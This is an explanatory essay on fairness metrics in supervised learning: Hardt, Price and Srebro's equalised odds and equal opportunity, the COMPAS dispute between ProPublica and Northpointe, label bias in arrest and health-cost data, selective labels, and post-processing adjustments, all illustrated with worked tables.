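# Equality of opportunity in supervised learning, and whether fairness metrics can stand in for moral judgement

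## Predictions, error rates and the dispute over COMPAS

Algorithmic fairness is a field of research in computer science, law and philosophy that studies when automated predictions treat people fairly. Banks use such predictions to decide who gets a loan, employers use them to sift applications, and American courts use them to help judge whether a defendant can safely be released before trial. Much of the field works with fairness metrics, which are statistics that compare a predictor's behaviour across groups, such as races or sexes. Their proponents offer them as measures of fairness. In 2016 three computer scientists, Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro, proposed that a predictor treats groups fairly when its error rates are the same for each of them. Reuben Binns, a researcher at Oxford, and others replied that such metrics rest on contested moral choices that the mathematics does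 not settle.

### From past cases to a decision

Most of these systems are built with supervised learning. A developer collects past cases whose outcome is known, such as ten years of loans, and a program searches them for a rule that predicts the outcome from what the lender knew when it made each loan. The lender then uses the rule to predict outcomes for new applicants.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes a prediction problem with three variables. The features, X, are the information the predictor works from, such as income or past debts. The target, Y, is the outcome it is trained to predict. For a lender, Y = 1 if the applicant repays and Y = 0 if the applicant defaults. The protected attribute, A, is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that defines the groups whose treatment by the predictor is to be compared. A group's base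 rate is the share of its members for whom Y = 1.

Many predictors produce a score that ranks people by how likely they are to have Y = 1. American lenders, for example, use FICO scores to judge credit risk. A lender picks a threshold and approves everyone above it. Lowering the threshold approves more people who would repay, but also more who would default. Someone has to decide whether it is worse to reject people who would repay or to approve people who would default, and they cannot determine that from the data.

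Suppose a lender sees 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. The figures below are invented, and they include something no real lender has, which is knowledge of what the refused applicants would have done with the money. ("Group A" is just the name of a group; the letter A alone still means the protected attribute.)

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay (Y = 1) | 800 | 500 |
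| of these, approved | 720 | 350 |
| of these, refused | 80 | 150 |
| Would default (Y = 0) | 200 | 500 |
| of these, approved | 60 | 100 |
| of these, refused | 140 | 400 |
| **Base rate** | 80% | 50% |
| **Approval rate** | 780 / 1,000 = 78% | 450 / 1,000 = 45% |
| **True positive rate** | 720 / 800 = 90% | 350 / 500 = 70% |
| **False positive rate** | 60 / 200 = 30% | 100 / 500 = 20% |
| **Positive predictive value** | 720 / 780 = 92.3% | 350 / 450 = 77.8% |

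The denominators are the most important part of the table. The true positive rate is the share of people who get the loan among those who would repay it. The false positive rate is the share who get the loan among those who would default. The positive predictive value is the share who repay among those who get the loan.

An applicant from group B and this lender could disagree about whether it treats the group unfairly, even though both have the arithmetic right. A group B applicant who would have repaid has a 30% chance of refusal, against 10% for such an applicant from group A, and could reasonably complain. The lender could answer that it already takes the larger risk on group B, because 22% of its borrowers from that group default, against 8% from group A.

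### Equal shares, and leaving the attribute out

An obvious test is demographic parity, which requires the same share of positive predictions, here loan approvals, in every group. The lender fails it, with approval rates of 78% and 45%. Hardt and colleagues reject the metric on two grounds and credit both to earlier work by the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and others.

One problem with demographic parity is that a lender can satisfy it while selecting borrowers poorly in one group. Suppose the lender approves 600 people in each group, choosing good payers in group A but choosing at random in group B. Demographic parity holds exactly, yet about 300 of the borrowers from group B will default. This can happen unintentionally if the lender has too little data on group B to tell which applicants will repay.

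The other objection is that parity rules out perfect prediction whenever base rates differ. A lender who knew the future, and lent to exactly the people who would repay, would approve 80% of group A and 50% of group B. To raise group B's rate to 80%, the lender would have to make 300 loans it knew would go bad. This objection is weaker for anyone who thinks the gap in base rates results from injustice, because decisions based on a perfect forecast would then reproduce that injustice.

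Another approach is to keep the protected attribute away from the predictor. Hardt and colleagues call this "fairness through unawareness" and dismiss it because of "redundant encodings", which are other features from which the protected attribute can be worked out. In a segregated city, a postcode reveals a lot about a person's race, and a first name and a school reveal more. A learning program uses whatever combination of features reduces its errors on past cases. If race helped to predict the outcome in those cases, the program can get much of the same information from the postcode, even when race is left out of the data.

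Leaving the attribute out of the records also makes the problem harder to see. Nobody could have filled in the lender table without knowing each applicant's group.

### What ProPublica measured

These distinctions became the subject of a public dispute in 2016 over COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a tool that estimates the risk that a person will commit another crime. The company Northpointe sold it to courts and prison systems. COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly in deciding whom to release before trial.

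COMPAS was "unaware" in the sense just described. *Machine Bias*, an article published by the investigative news organisation ProPublica in May 2016, reported that race was not among the 137 questions behind the scores produced by COMPAS's developer, Northpointe. (The company, now trading as equivant, later said in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of those items play no part in the risk score.) But the questionnaire asked whether a parent had ever gone to prison, and Northpointe's co-founder Tim Brennan described the problem with unawareness when he told ProPublica that it is hard to build a score without items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness: "If those are omitted from your risk assessment, accuracy goes down."

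ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters obtained the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept only those from assessments before trial, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. In a random check of 400 cases, just under 4% of the matches were wrong. The reporters counted people as reoffending if police arrested them for a new offense within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. They classed both medium and high scores as "higher risk" because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in these than in low scores.

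A high false positive rate is lenient in lending but harsh in the COMPAS setting, because the labels mean different things. For the lender, Y = 1 means repayment, and a positive prediction brings a loan. In the COMPAS data, Y = 1 means reoffending, and a positive prediction can keep someone in jail. A false negative therefore hurts a loan applicant by refusing someone who would have repaid, while a false positive hurts a defendant by giving a higher-risk label to someone who would not have reoffended.

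| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended (Y = 1) | 1,901 | 966 |
| of these, higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| of these, low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend (Y = 0) | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| of these, higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| of these, low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| **Base rate** | 51% | 39% |
| **False positive rate** | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| **False negative rate** | 28.0% | 47.7% |
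| **Positive predictive value** | 63% | 59% |

Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labeled Black defendants higher-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, it had given white defendants low scores far more often than Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

Comparing these figures with the lender's requires reversing the labels, so that Y = 1 means not reoffending and the positive prediction is a low score. The true positive rates are then 55% for Black defendants and 77% for white defendants, a wider gap than that between the lender's 70% and 90%. This reversal assumes that a high score harms the defendant, which depends on how the court uses it. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, notes that some agencies use risk scores to direct help towards people, in which case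 a high score may be a benefit.

### What Northpointe answered

Northpointe replied with a 37-page critique, arguing mainly that the tool was equally predictive for both races: about 60% of the people it labelled higher risk went on to reoffend, whether they were Black or white. In a passage ProPublica quoted in its response, Northpointe called the gap in error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores are distributed differently. It also said the error rates were of no practical use to people working in criminal justice. This objection has some merit. A judge knows a defendant's score but not whether the defendant will reoffend, so the judge can use the fact that about 60% of people labelled higher risk reoffend, but not an error rate that applies only to people who will not reoffend.

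Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, told ProPublica that a system could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's. A defendant who will not reoffend cares about the chance of being wrongly labelled higher risk, which was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white ones.

Both sides used the same counts but different denominators. COMPAS gave the higher-risk label to 805 Black defendants who did not reoffend. They made up 45% of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, which is the figure ProPublica reported, and 37% of the 2,174 Black defendants with the higher-risk label. The corresponding figures for white defendants were 23% and 41%. COMPAS therefore looks much harsher on Black defendants by the first measure, but slightly harsher on white defendants by the second.

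The denominator of the false positive rate is always the number of people with Y = 0, but people often use the number predicted to have the trait instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the rate that way, although the disparity it then discusses was calculated with the correct denominator. Even ProPublica's reply to Northpointe at one point presents the 45% false positive rate for Black defendants as a share of those rated higher-risk.

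Other researchers soon confirmed both readings. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016), in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, reanalysed about 5,000 of the cases. Among defendants with a score of seven, 60% of the white and 61% of the Black defendants reoffended, and the rates were close at the other scores too. But among defendants who did not reoffend, 42% of the Black and 22% of the white defendants had a medium or high score. If a score means the same thing in both groups and one group has a higher base rate of reoffending, more of that group will score above the threshold, including some people who will not reoffend. Several teams proved in 2016 that when base rates differ, no realistic score can both mean the same thing in each group and have equal error rates.

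Northpointe had also objected to ProPublica's threshold, arguing that medium scores should not count as a prediction of crime. The objection fails because error rates are also unequal when only "high" scores count. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* reports that Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as their white counterparts to get a high score. Chouldechova found unequal error rates at every threshold, and roughly equal positive predictive values (predictive parity) at ProPublica's threshold and above.

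But ProPublica overreached in the same response when it wrote that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. By its own counts, 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants. ProPublica was relying on the likelihood ratio, the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, which is 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. That ratio measures how much a higher-risk label raises the odds of reoffending. White defendants start with lower odds, so a larger increase still leaves them less likely to reoffend.

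### What the figures leave open

ProPublica also made an argument that did not depend on error rates. In a regression that held prior crimes, later reoffending, age and gender constant, Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the regression left out education and employment, which Northpointe told ProPublica its formula also uses. Redundant encodings would produce roughly this kind of gap even in a tool that does not use race as an input. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) applies causal methods to the same data and concludes that race causes higher scores, and that models like COMPAS amplify the bias already in their data. Such results depend heavily on which variables the analyst holds fixed. Corbett-Davies and colleagues had also pointed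 out that nobody could fully assess COMPAS for bias while Northpointe kept the formula secret.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year sample, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. ProPublica's central finding largely holds, because the mistake hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates. Those rates are calculated separately for non-reoffenders and reoffenders, and adding more reoffenders does not change how COMPAS scored the rest. The positive predictive values are calculated from reoffenders and non-reoffenders together, so the 63% and 59% figures are too high.

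The records show arrests rather than offences, which is a harder problem. Corbett-Davies and colleagues warn that police may arrest Black people more often than white people who commit the same offence. If so, policing matters as much as conduct in explaining some of the "correct" predictions in the table and part of the gap in base rates on which Northpointe's defence depends.

Almost everyone in the dispute assumed that the issue was the difference between the races. Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no difference. The county would still have been jailing people for crimes they had not committed, based on a forecast that was wrong about four times in ten.

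That December, ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported that Broward County had not changed how it used the scores. Hardt, Price and Srebro had by then published their proposal to equalise error rates, and they call its full form equalised odds. Srebro told ProPublica that without it, one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the algorithm.

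## Equalised odds and equal opportunity, and what they assume about the outcome

Equalised odds requires that people with the same outcome have the same chance of a positive prediction, whichever group they belong to. To satisfy this, a lender must approve the same share of repayers in every group, and the same share of defaulters in every group. Equal opportunity keeps only the requirement about repayers.

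Hardt and colleagues state the stronger metric as a condition on three variables. Write Ŷ for the prediction, so that Ŷ = 1 is an approval. A predictor satisfies equalised odds if Ŷ and A are independent conditional on Y. In other words, for someone who already knows whether an applicant would repay, learning the applicant's group gives no further clue about whether the lender said yes. Approval rates can still differ between groups, but only because repayment rates do. When each variable takes just two values, the condition comes to a pair of equations:

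Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 0)

The upper equation equalises the true positive rates and the lower equalises the false positive rates. Equal opportunity requires only the upper equation. Hardt and colleagues suggest it for cases where Y = 1 is the "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan or earning a promotion.

The lender in the earlier table fails both metrics. It approves 90% of group A's repayers and 70% of group B's, which breaks the upper equation. It also approves 30% of group A's defaulters and 20% of group B's, which breaks the lower one. To satisfy equal opportunity, it could approve 450 of group B's 500 repayers instead of 350, or cut its approvals among group A's 800 repayers from 720 to 560. Both changes make the rates equal, so they satisfy the metric equally well.

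### The case for comparing people with the same outcome

Hardt and colleagues meant these metrics to fix the problems with demographic parity, so it makes sense to test them on the two examples that counted against parity. The lender who knew the future violates parity but satisfies equalised odds, because the true positive rate is 100% and the false positive rate is zero in every group. Equalised odds also becomes easier to satisfy as imperfect predictions improve.

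The other lender approved 600 people from each group, but chose at random in group B. It approved 75% of group A's 800 repayers and only about 60% of group B's 500, so it satisfies parity but fails equal opportunity.

A lender can still satisfy equal opportunity while selecting at random within one group. If it approves 750 people at random from group B, it reaches about 375 of the repayers, or 75%, the same share as in group A, along with about 375 people who will default. This satisfies equal opportunity but not equalised odds, because the lender approves about 75% of group B's defaulters and none of group A's.

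This loophole is less damaging than it looks because it costs the lender a great deal of money. Hardt and colleagues describe their approach as moving the "burden of uncertainty" from the protected group to the decision maker. A lender that cannot tell group B's repayers from its defaulters would normally refuse most of them. Under equal opportunity, it has to lend to both and absorb the bad loans. It can reduce that cost by collecting better information about group B, whereas a group B applicant cannot improve the lender's data. A lender that cared only about profit might never find a small group worth the expense of learning to assess.

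The argument depends on how the lender closes the gap. As Hardt and colleagues acknowledge, a predictor that refuses everyone satisfies equalised odds. They assume that the decision maker will choose the least costly predictor that meets the metric. This excludes such absurd cases but does not guarantee that anybody in group B gains. In their study of credit scores, equalised odds made loans slightly harder to get for reliable borrowers in every group.

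### What an oblivious measure cannot see

Hardt and colleagues call both metrics oblivious because they depend only on the joint distribution of the prediction, the target and the protected attribute. For the lender, the eight counts in the table, four for each group, give this distribution. Demographic parity and positive predictive value also depend only on these counts, so none of the four measures shows whether the lender looked at income or at first names.

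Hardt and colleagues chose this limitation deliberately. Outsiders often cannot see how a commercial score such as COMPAS works, but they can compare its outputs with actual outcomes. Going further would also require judgements about what particular features mean and what causes what, which Hardt and colleagues wanted to avoid. They then proved how serious the limitation is by constructing two lending scenarios that seem morally different but produce identical data.

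Both scenarios code A and Y as −1 and 1, with half the applicants in each group. In the profiling scenario the lender has two features. X₁ is something like the language an applicant speaks at home. It reveals the applicant's group exactly and carries no other information about repayment. X₂ is a financial record, equal to Y plus random noise from a standard bell curve, so it is related to group membership only through repayment. About 88% of group 1 repay, against 12% of group −1. The most accurate score adds the two features together:

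R* = X₁ + X₂

Two applicants with the same financial record, X₂ = 0, then get scores of 1 and −1, which correspond to an 88% and a 12% chance of repaying. Their groups account for the whole difference. A score that uses X₂ alone seems fairer, and it satisfies equalised odds.

In the wealth scenario, the lender has a single feature, X₃, the applicant's wealth. One group is richer than the other, but people with the same wealth are equally likely to repay whatever their group. The most accurate score is R* = X₃, which does not seem to discriminate directly against anyone but fails equalised odds. The lender has to use X₃ − A to satisfy the metric, which subtracts a point from the score of every member of the richer group and adds a point to the score of every member of the poorer one.

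Hardt and colleagues choose the distribution of wealth so that both scenarios produce the same figures. In the profiling scenario, repayers in group a have scores centred on a + 1 and defaulters have scores centred on a − 1. Wealth in group a is a mixture of the same two distributions, in the same proportions. In both scenarios, someone with score r repays with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−2r)). If the lender approves everyone with a score above zero, it approves about 98% of the repayers in group 1 and 50% of those in group −1, whether it profiles people or looks at their wealth.

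An auditor who has only predictions, outcomes and groups would therefore see the same data in both cases. In both cases, equalised odds counts against R*, while a test of whether equal scores mean equal chances of repayment supports it. A more sophisticated statistic would not help, because it would be calculated from the same data. Even adding the features does not distinguish the cases, since a single dataset can contain all three features, with X₃ equal to X₁ + X₂, and be consistent with either account of what causes repayment. The auditor has to know that one column records language and another records wealth.

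A violation of equalised odds is a reason to investigate, but the proof shows that it can't settle whether the decisions are unfair. In both scenarios, repayers in one group have half the chance of a loan, and somebody ought to find out why. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, conclude from a related analysis that equalised odds and similar criteria are "ultimately misleading". That goes too far if the metric is used only to prompt an investigation.

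### Arrests as a record of offending

The proof assumes that Y is correct. If it is not, the metrics compare the wrong people. This is a risk with COMPAS because its records show arrests, not offences. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that COMPAS is unbiased as a measure of rearrest but biased as a measure of reoffending. For example, living in a heavily policed neighbourhood correctly predicts a higher chance of arrest, but is much less informative about a person's conduct.

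In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) test how much "hidden recidivists", people who reoffend without being caught, could change the error rates. To keep the main analysis simple, they assume that police never arrest an innocent person and that all hidden recidivists are white. They then consider the case where white defendants really reoffended as often as Black defendants. For this to be true, 12% of the white defendants, or about 294 people in ProPublica's table, would have to be hidden recidivists.

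The answer depends on what scores those 294 people had, which nobody knows. The table below applies the method to ProPublica's counts.

| | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants, as recorded | 44.9% | 28.0% |
| White defendants, as recorded | 23.5% | 47.7% |
| White, if all 294 had low scores | 29.2% | 59.9% |
| White, if all 294 had higher-risk scores | 4.6% | 36.6% |
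| White, if the 294 had the same mix of scores as recorded reoffenders | 16.4% | 47.7% |

White and Black defendants' error rates remain unequal whatever is assumed about the 294 hidden recidivists. If they resemble the recorded recidivists, the gap in false positive rates grows from 21 percentage points to 29. This weakens the defence that COMPAS's unequal error rates merely reflect unequal rates of reoffending, because the gap remains even when both groups are assumed to reoffend at the same rate.

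Evidence suggests that arrests exaggerate offending by Black people for drug crimes, but not for violent crimes. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova cite surveys in which white people were at least as likely to use or sell drugs, although Black people were more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 American states between 2007 and 2016, each with one offender and one victim. Police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, but generally arrested white offenders at higher rates for robbery and assault. Much of that difference arose because arrest rates were lower in places where Black people made up more of the offenders. Police may put fewer resources into the less serious crimes against Black victims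 there, or residents who distrust the police may cooperate less.

Some researchers have recommended using only arrests for violent crime, arguing that police have less discretion over them. These findings suggest that this would change the bias without removing it. The findings also exclude unreported crimes.

In more recent experiments, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) deliberately mislabelled some of the disadvantaged group's positive examples as negative before training models. This affected equal opportunity considerably more than leaving members of that group out of the training data did, and changing just a fifth of the labels could have a sizeable effect.

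*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) studies models that outline objects in images. The researchers started with accurate outlines, corrupted those for one group, and compared the accuracy gap a developer would measure with the real one. The measured gap was wrong in every dataset, and it was too large when they had enlarged the outlines. A developer who tried to close it could have made the real gap worse. The study measured overlap between outlines, but error rates can be wrong in the same way whenever a developer checks a model against the biased labels it was trained on.

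### Health costs as a substitute for health

Sometimes the records are accurate but describe the wrong thing. American health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex illnesses who would benefit from extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, these tools are applied to about 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the inputs, scores and outcomes for one of the most widely used.

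The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm did not use race, and ranked patients by a risk score. The hospital automatically identified everyone above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The programme was meant for people with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted each patient's healthcare costs.

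The algorithm predicted costs well for both races. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. This is because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, distrust of doctors, and the way doctors treat Black patients. Because the algorithm treated low cost as a sign of good health, it rated patients who needed care but did not get it as healthy.

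Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer selection, replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new algorithms on the same data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. The table shows the patients each algorithm placed in the top 3%.

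| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three could reasonably be used to measure who needs help, but the choice between them can nearly double the share of Black patients. When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Predicting a combination of health and cost instead reduced that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

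The study tested what scores meant in each group and did not calculate true positive rates, but equal opportunity would have the same weakness. Suppose Y = 1 means "will cost a lot". Equal opportunity then requires that high-cost Black and white patients have the same chance of a place. A seriously ill Black patient who rarely sees a doctor does not cost a lot, so the true positive rate leaves that patient out.

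### Outcomes that nobody observed

The lender table included outcomes for refused applicants, which no real lender has. Researchers call the problem of these missing outcomes the selective labels problem. It also affects bail decisions, since a court cannot learn whether a person it jailed would have fled.

Without the invented figures, the lender's records show 720 repayers in group A and 350 in group B. All of them received loans, because only borrowers can repay. The lender's true positive rate therefore appears to be 100% in both groups, which satisfies equal opportunity perfectly, when the real rates are 90% and 70%. The same thing happens if the lender records everyone it refused as a defaulter. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) expresses the distortion as a formula:

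observed true positive rate = real true positive rate × κ

Here κ is the number of people who would repay divided by the number labelled as repayers in the data. It is 800/720 for group A and 500/350 for group B, and both products come to 100%. Correcting the rates requires knowing κ for each group, and κ again depends on whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

A new predictor can also look fair on old records. Suppose the lender builds one that approves 90% of the past borrowers who repaid, in each group. The applicants the lender used to refuse look weaker on paper, so suppose the new predictor approves only half of the ones who would have repaid. When both sets of repayers are counted, it approves 688 of 800 in group A (86%) and 390 of 500 in group B (78%). The gap returns because the old policy kept more of group B's good payers out of the records.

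*Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) proves that this can happen systematically. If the old policy gave one group more benefit of the doubt, then under certain conditions a predictor that satisfies equal opportunity on the old data will disadvantage the other group when the lender applies it to everyone. In their simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, this happened whenever the equalised true positive rate was between 58% and 95%.

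Kallus and Zhou also examined the New York police's stop-and-frisk records. They trained a model to predict who was carrying a weapon and adjusted it to satisfy equal opportunity, with innocence as the favourable outcome. Among the people police had stopped, the model wrongly targeted 11% of the innocent in every group. When they reweighted the data to match the city's population, the figure was still 11% for white non-Hispanic people, but it rose to 14% for Black people, 15% for Black Hispanic people and 20% for white Hispanic people. These estimates assume that, within a precinct and racial group, the people police stopped resemble other residents in everything else the model uses, including the reasons officers gave for suspicion. That is hard to believe, so the figures are better evidence of how the disparity arises than of how large it is.

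Reweighting can correct for the missing outcomes of rejected applicants if the old decisions depended only on information in the records, but it fails if a loan officer also reacted to something nobody wrote down. Lenders have long tried to estimate these outcomes, a practice they call reject inference, but according to *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021), most methods for building fair predictors make no adjustment for them.

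### Two assumptions about data

Anyone who uses a fairness metric relies on some belief about how the data relate to the world. The computer scientists Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian describe two opposed beliefs. They first distinguish what a decision maker cares about from what it can record. For example, a college may want to admit students with potential, but it can measure only their later grades.

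They use "what you see is what you get" for the belief that the records keep people in roughly the right positions relative to one another, so that students with better grades really did have more potential. On their analysis, equalised odds and equal opportunity depend on this belief about outcomes, because both metrics compare people with the same recorded outcome Y.

The other belief, "we're all equal", is that the groups are essentially the same in the quality that matters, so any large difference in the records comes from the way society produced those records. Some people hold it as a factual claim, and others as a policy, because they think a decision maker should disregard differences that people could not control, such as the quality of their schools. Either way, it supports demographic parity. If two groups have the same potential, a college that admits them at different rates has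 made a mistake, even if its predictions match the grades perfectly.

This explains why people can agree on the numbers and disagree on the metric, but it does not cover every case. In the hospital data, what you see is not what you get, because costs understate Black patients' needs. But the groups were not equal either: Black patients had an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions, and white patients had 1.2. Demographic parity would have required giving Black patients, who made up about 12% of the sample, about 12% of the places. The biased algorithm already gave them 17.7%. Obermeyer and colleagues could see the problem only because they had measured health separately and did not have to make assumptions about it.

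### Is it enough to choose a reliable target?

Hardt and colleagues anticipated much of this. They advise developers to choose reliable target variables, warn that the measurement of Y may be biased, and call for scrutiny by people who know the field. They add that all supervised learning needs good outcome data, and that its broad success shows such data often exist. This last point is weak because developers usually judge success by how well a model predicts the recorded outcome, and the hospital algorithm succeeded by that standard.

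The advice works well when a better measure is available. The manufacturer already had the health data, and changing the target removed most of the bias. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets With Subgroup Learnability* (2025) tests a way to choose the target from a small sample, comparing total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as outcomes for 1,024 patients. But such a method can choose only among recorded outcomes. No database lists every crime, so a developer of a tool like COMPAS can at best report how the error rates would change under different assumptions about unrecorded crime. For a lender, repayment is already a reliable target, but it is missing for everyone the lender refused. To find out whether they would have repaid, the lender would have to make some loans it expects to lose money on.

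The target can also be accurate and still be a poor basis for comparison. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, give the example of employers who discriminate against disabled people, who then find it harder to repay loans. The lender's records of who repaid are correct. Equal opportunity protects the disabled applicants who would repay, but it does nothing for those who would have been able to repay if someone had hired them.

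The choice of target can be objectionable even without any past injustice. *Relative notions of fairness*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of an employer that wants to hire people who will accept a particularly low salary. The employer could record exactly who accepts low pay, predict it accurately and satisfy equal opportunity across every group. Few people would say it had given applicants a fair chance at the job, however good its data were.

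## How a predictor is adjusted to equalise error rates, and what it costs

A lender whose predictor fails equalised odds can fix the problem by post-processing, a method proposed by Hardt and colleagues that changes a trained predictor's outputs but not the predictor itself. The lender works out the adjustment from past predictions, outcomes and groups. After that, it needs only each new applicant's prediction and group. This suits organisations that buy their models from a vendor and cannot retrain them. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tests six methods of this kind on a replica of a Canadian college's early-warning system. Post-processing requires the lender to use each applicant's group in the decision, which anti-discrimination law may not allow.

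### Adjusting yes-or-no decisions

Suppose the lender from the earlier table has only a yes or a no for each applicant. Each group is a point on a graph, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical. Group A is at (0.3, 0.9) and group B is at (0.2, 0.7). Equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point, while equal opportunity requires only that they have the same true positive rate.

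The lender can move a group's point by overriding some predictions at random. For each group, it chooses the probability of giving a loan to an applicant whose prediction is yes and the probability for one whose prediction is no. If both are 0, nobody gets a loan and the group's point moves to (0, 0), and if both are 1, everybody gets one and the point moves to (1, 1). Reversing every prediction would put group A at (0.7, 0.1). The lender can reach any point in the quadrilateral whose corners are these three points and the group's original point by mixing these policies with the original predictions.

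The two polygons overlap, and the overlap contains every pair of rates that the groups can share. The lender wants the pair with the lowest total cost, counting a cost for each bad loan it makes and each good borrower it refuses. This total changes linearly with the four probabilities, so finding the best pair is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly and that always has a solution at a corner of the allowed region.

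For this lender the important corner is where the upper edge of group A's polygon, from (0, 0) to (0.3, 0.9), crosses the upper edge of group B's, from (0.2, 0.7) to (1, 1):

3x = 0.7 + 0.375(x − 0.2)

The adjusted predictor has a false positive rate of 5/21, about 24%, and a true positive rate of 5/7, about 71%. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, this is the best the lender can do while keeping error rates equal. It makes 538 mistakes on average among the 2,000 applicants, up from 390 before the adjustment. Approving everyone would lead to 700 mistakes, and refusing everyone would lead to 1,300.

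To reach that point, the lender gives loans to 79% of the group A applicants predicted yes, chosen by lottery. In group B, it approves everyone predicted yes and one in 21 of those predicted no. On average, 149 fewer creditworthy people in group A and 7 more in group B get loans.

Applicants fare no better under equal opportunity here. The lender loses least by giving both groups a true positive rate of 70%, which group B already has. It therefore refuses 160 more applicants in group A who would have repaid, and changes nothing for group B.

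| Average number approved | Before | Equalised odds | Equal opportunity at 70% | Equal opportunity at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A repayers (of 800) | 720 | 571 | 560 | 720 |
| Group A defaulters (of 200) | 60 | 48 | 47 | 60 |
| Group B repayers (of 500) | 350 | 357 | 350 | 450 |
| Group B defaulters (of 500) | 100 | 119 | 100 | 367 |
| **Total mistakes** | 390 | 538 | 537 | 557 |

The last column also satisfies equal opportunity, but by raising group B to group A's rate. Compared with the 70% solution, it adds 260 good borrowers and 280 bad loans, so it is cheaper if refusing a good borrower costs more than about 1.08 times (280/260) as much as making a bad loan. Above about 2.1 times, approving everyone is cheapest. A small change in the costs the lender assigns to these mistakes can therefore switch the cheaper solution from one in which 160 people in group A lose their loans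 to one in which 100 more people in group B get them.

### Adjusting scores

The lender can do better with scores, because they distinguish a strong yes from a weak one. As the lender lowers the threshold from one that nobody passes to one that everybody passes, the true positive rate plotted against the false positive rate traces a line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A score unrelated to repayment produces a straight diagonal. The better a score separates repayers from defaulters, the closer its curve comes to the top left corner, where every repayer gets a loan and no defaulter does.

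Equal opportunity is simple to achieve with scores. The lender picks a true positive rate and uses each group's ROC curve to find the threshold that gives that rate. This requires one threshold per group and no randomisation. The lender can then compare different true positive rates to find the one that costs it least.

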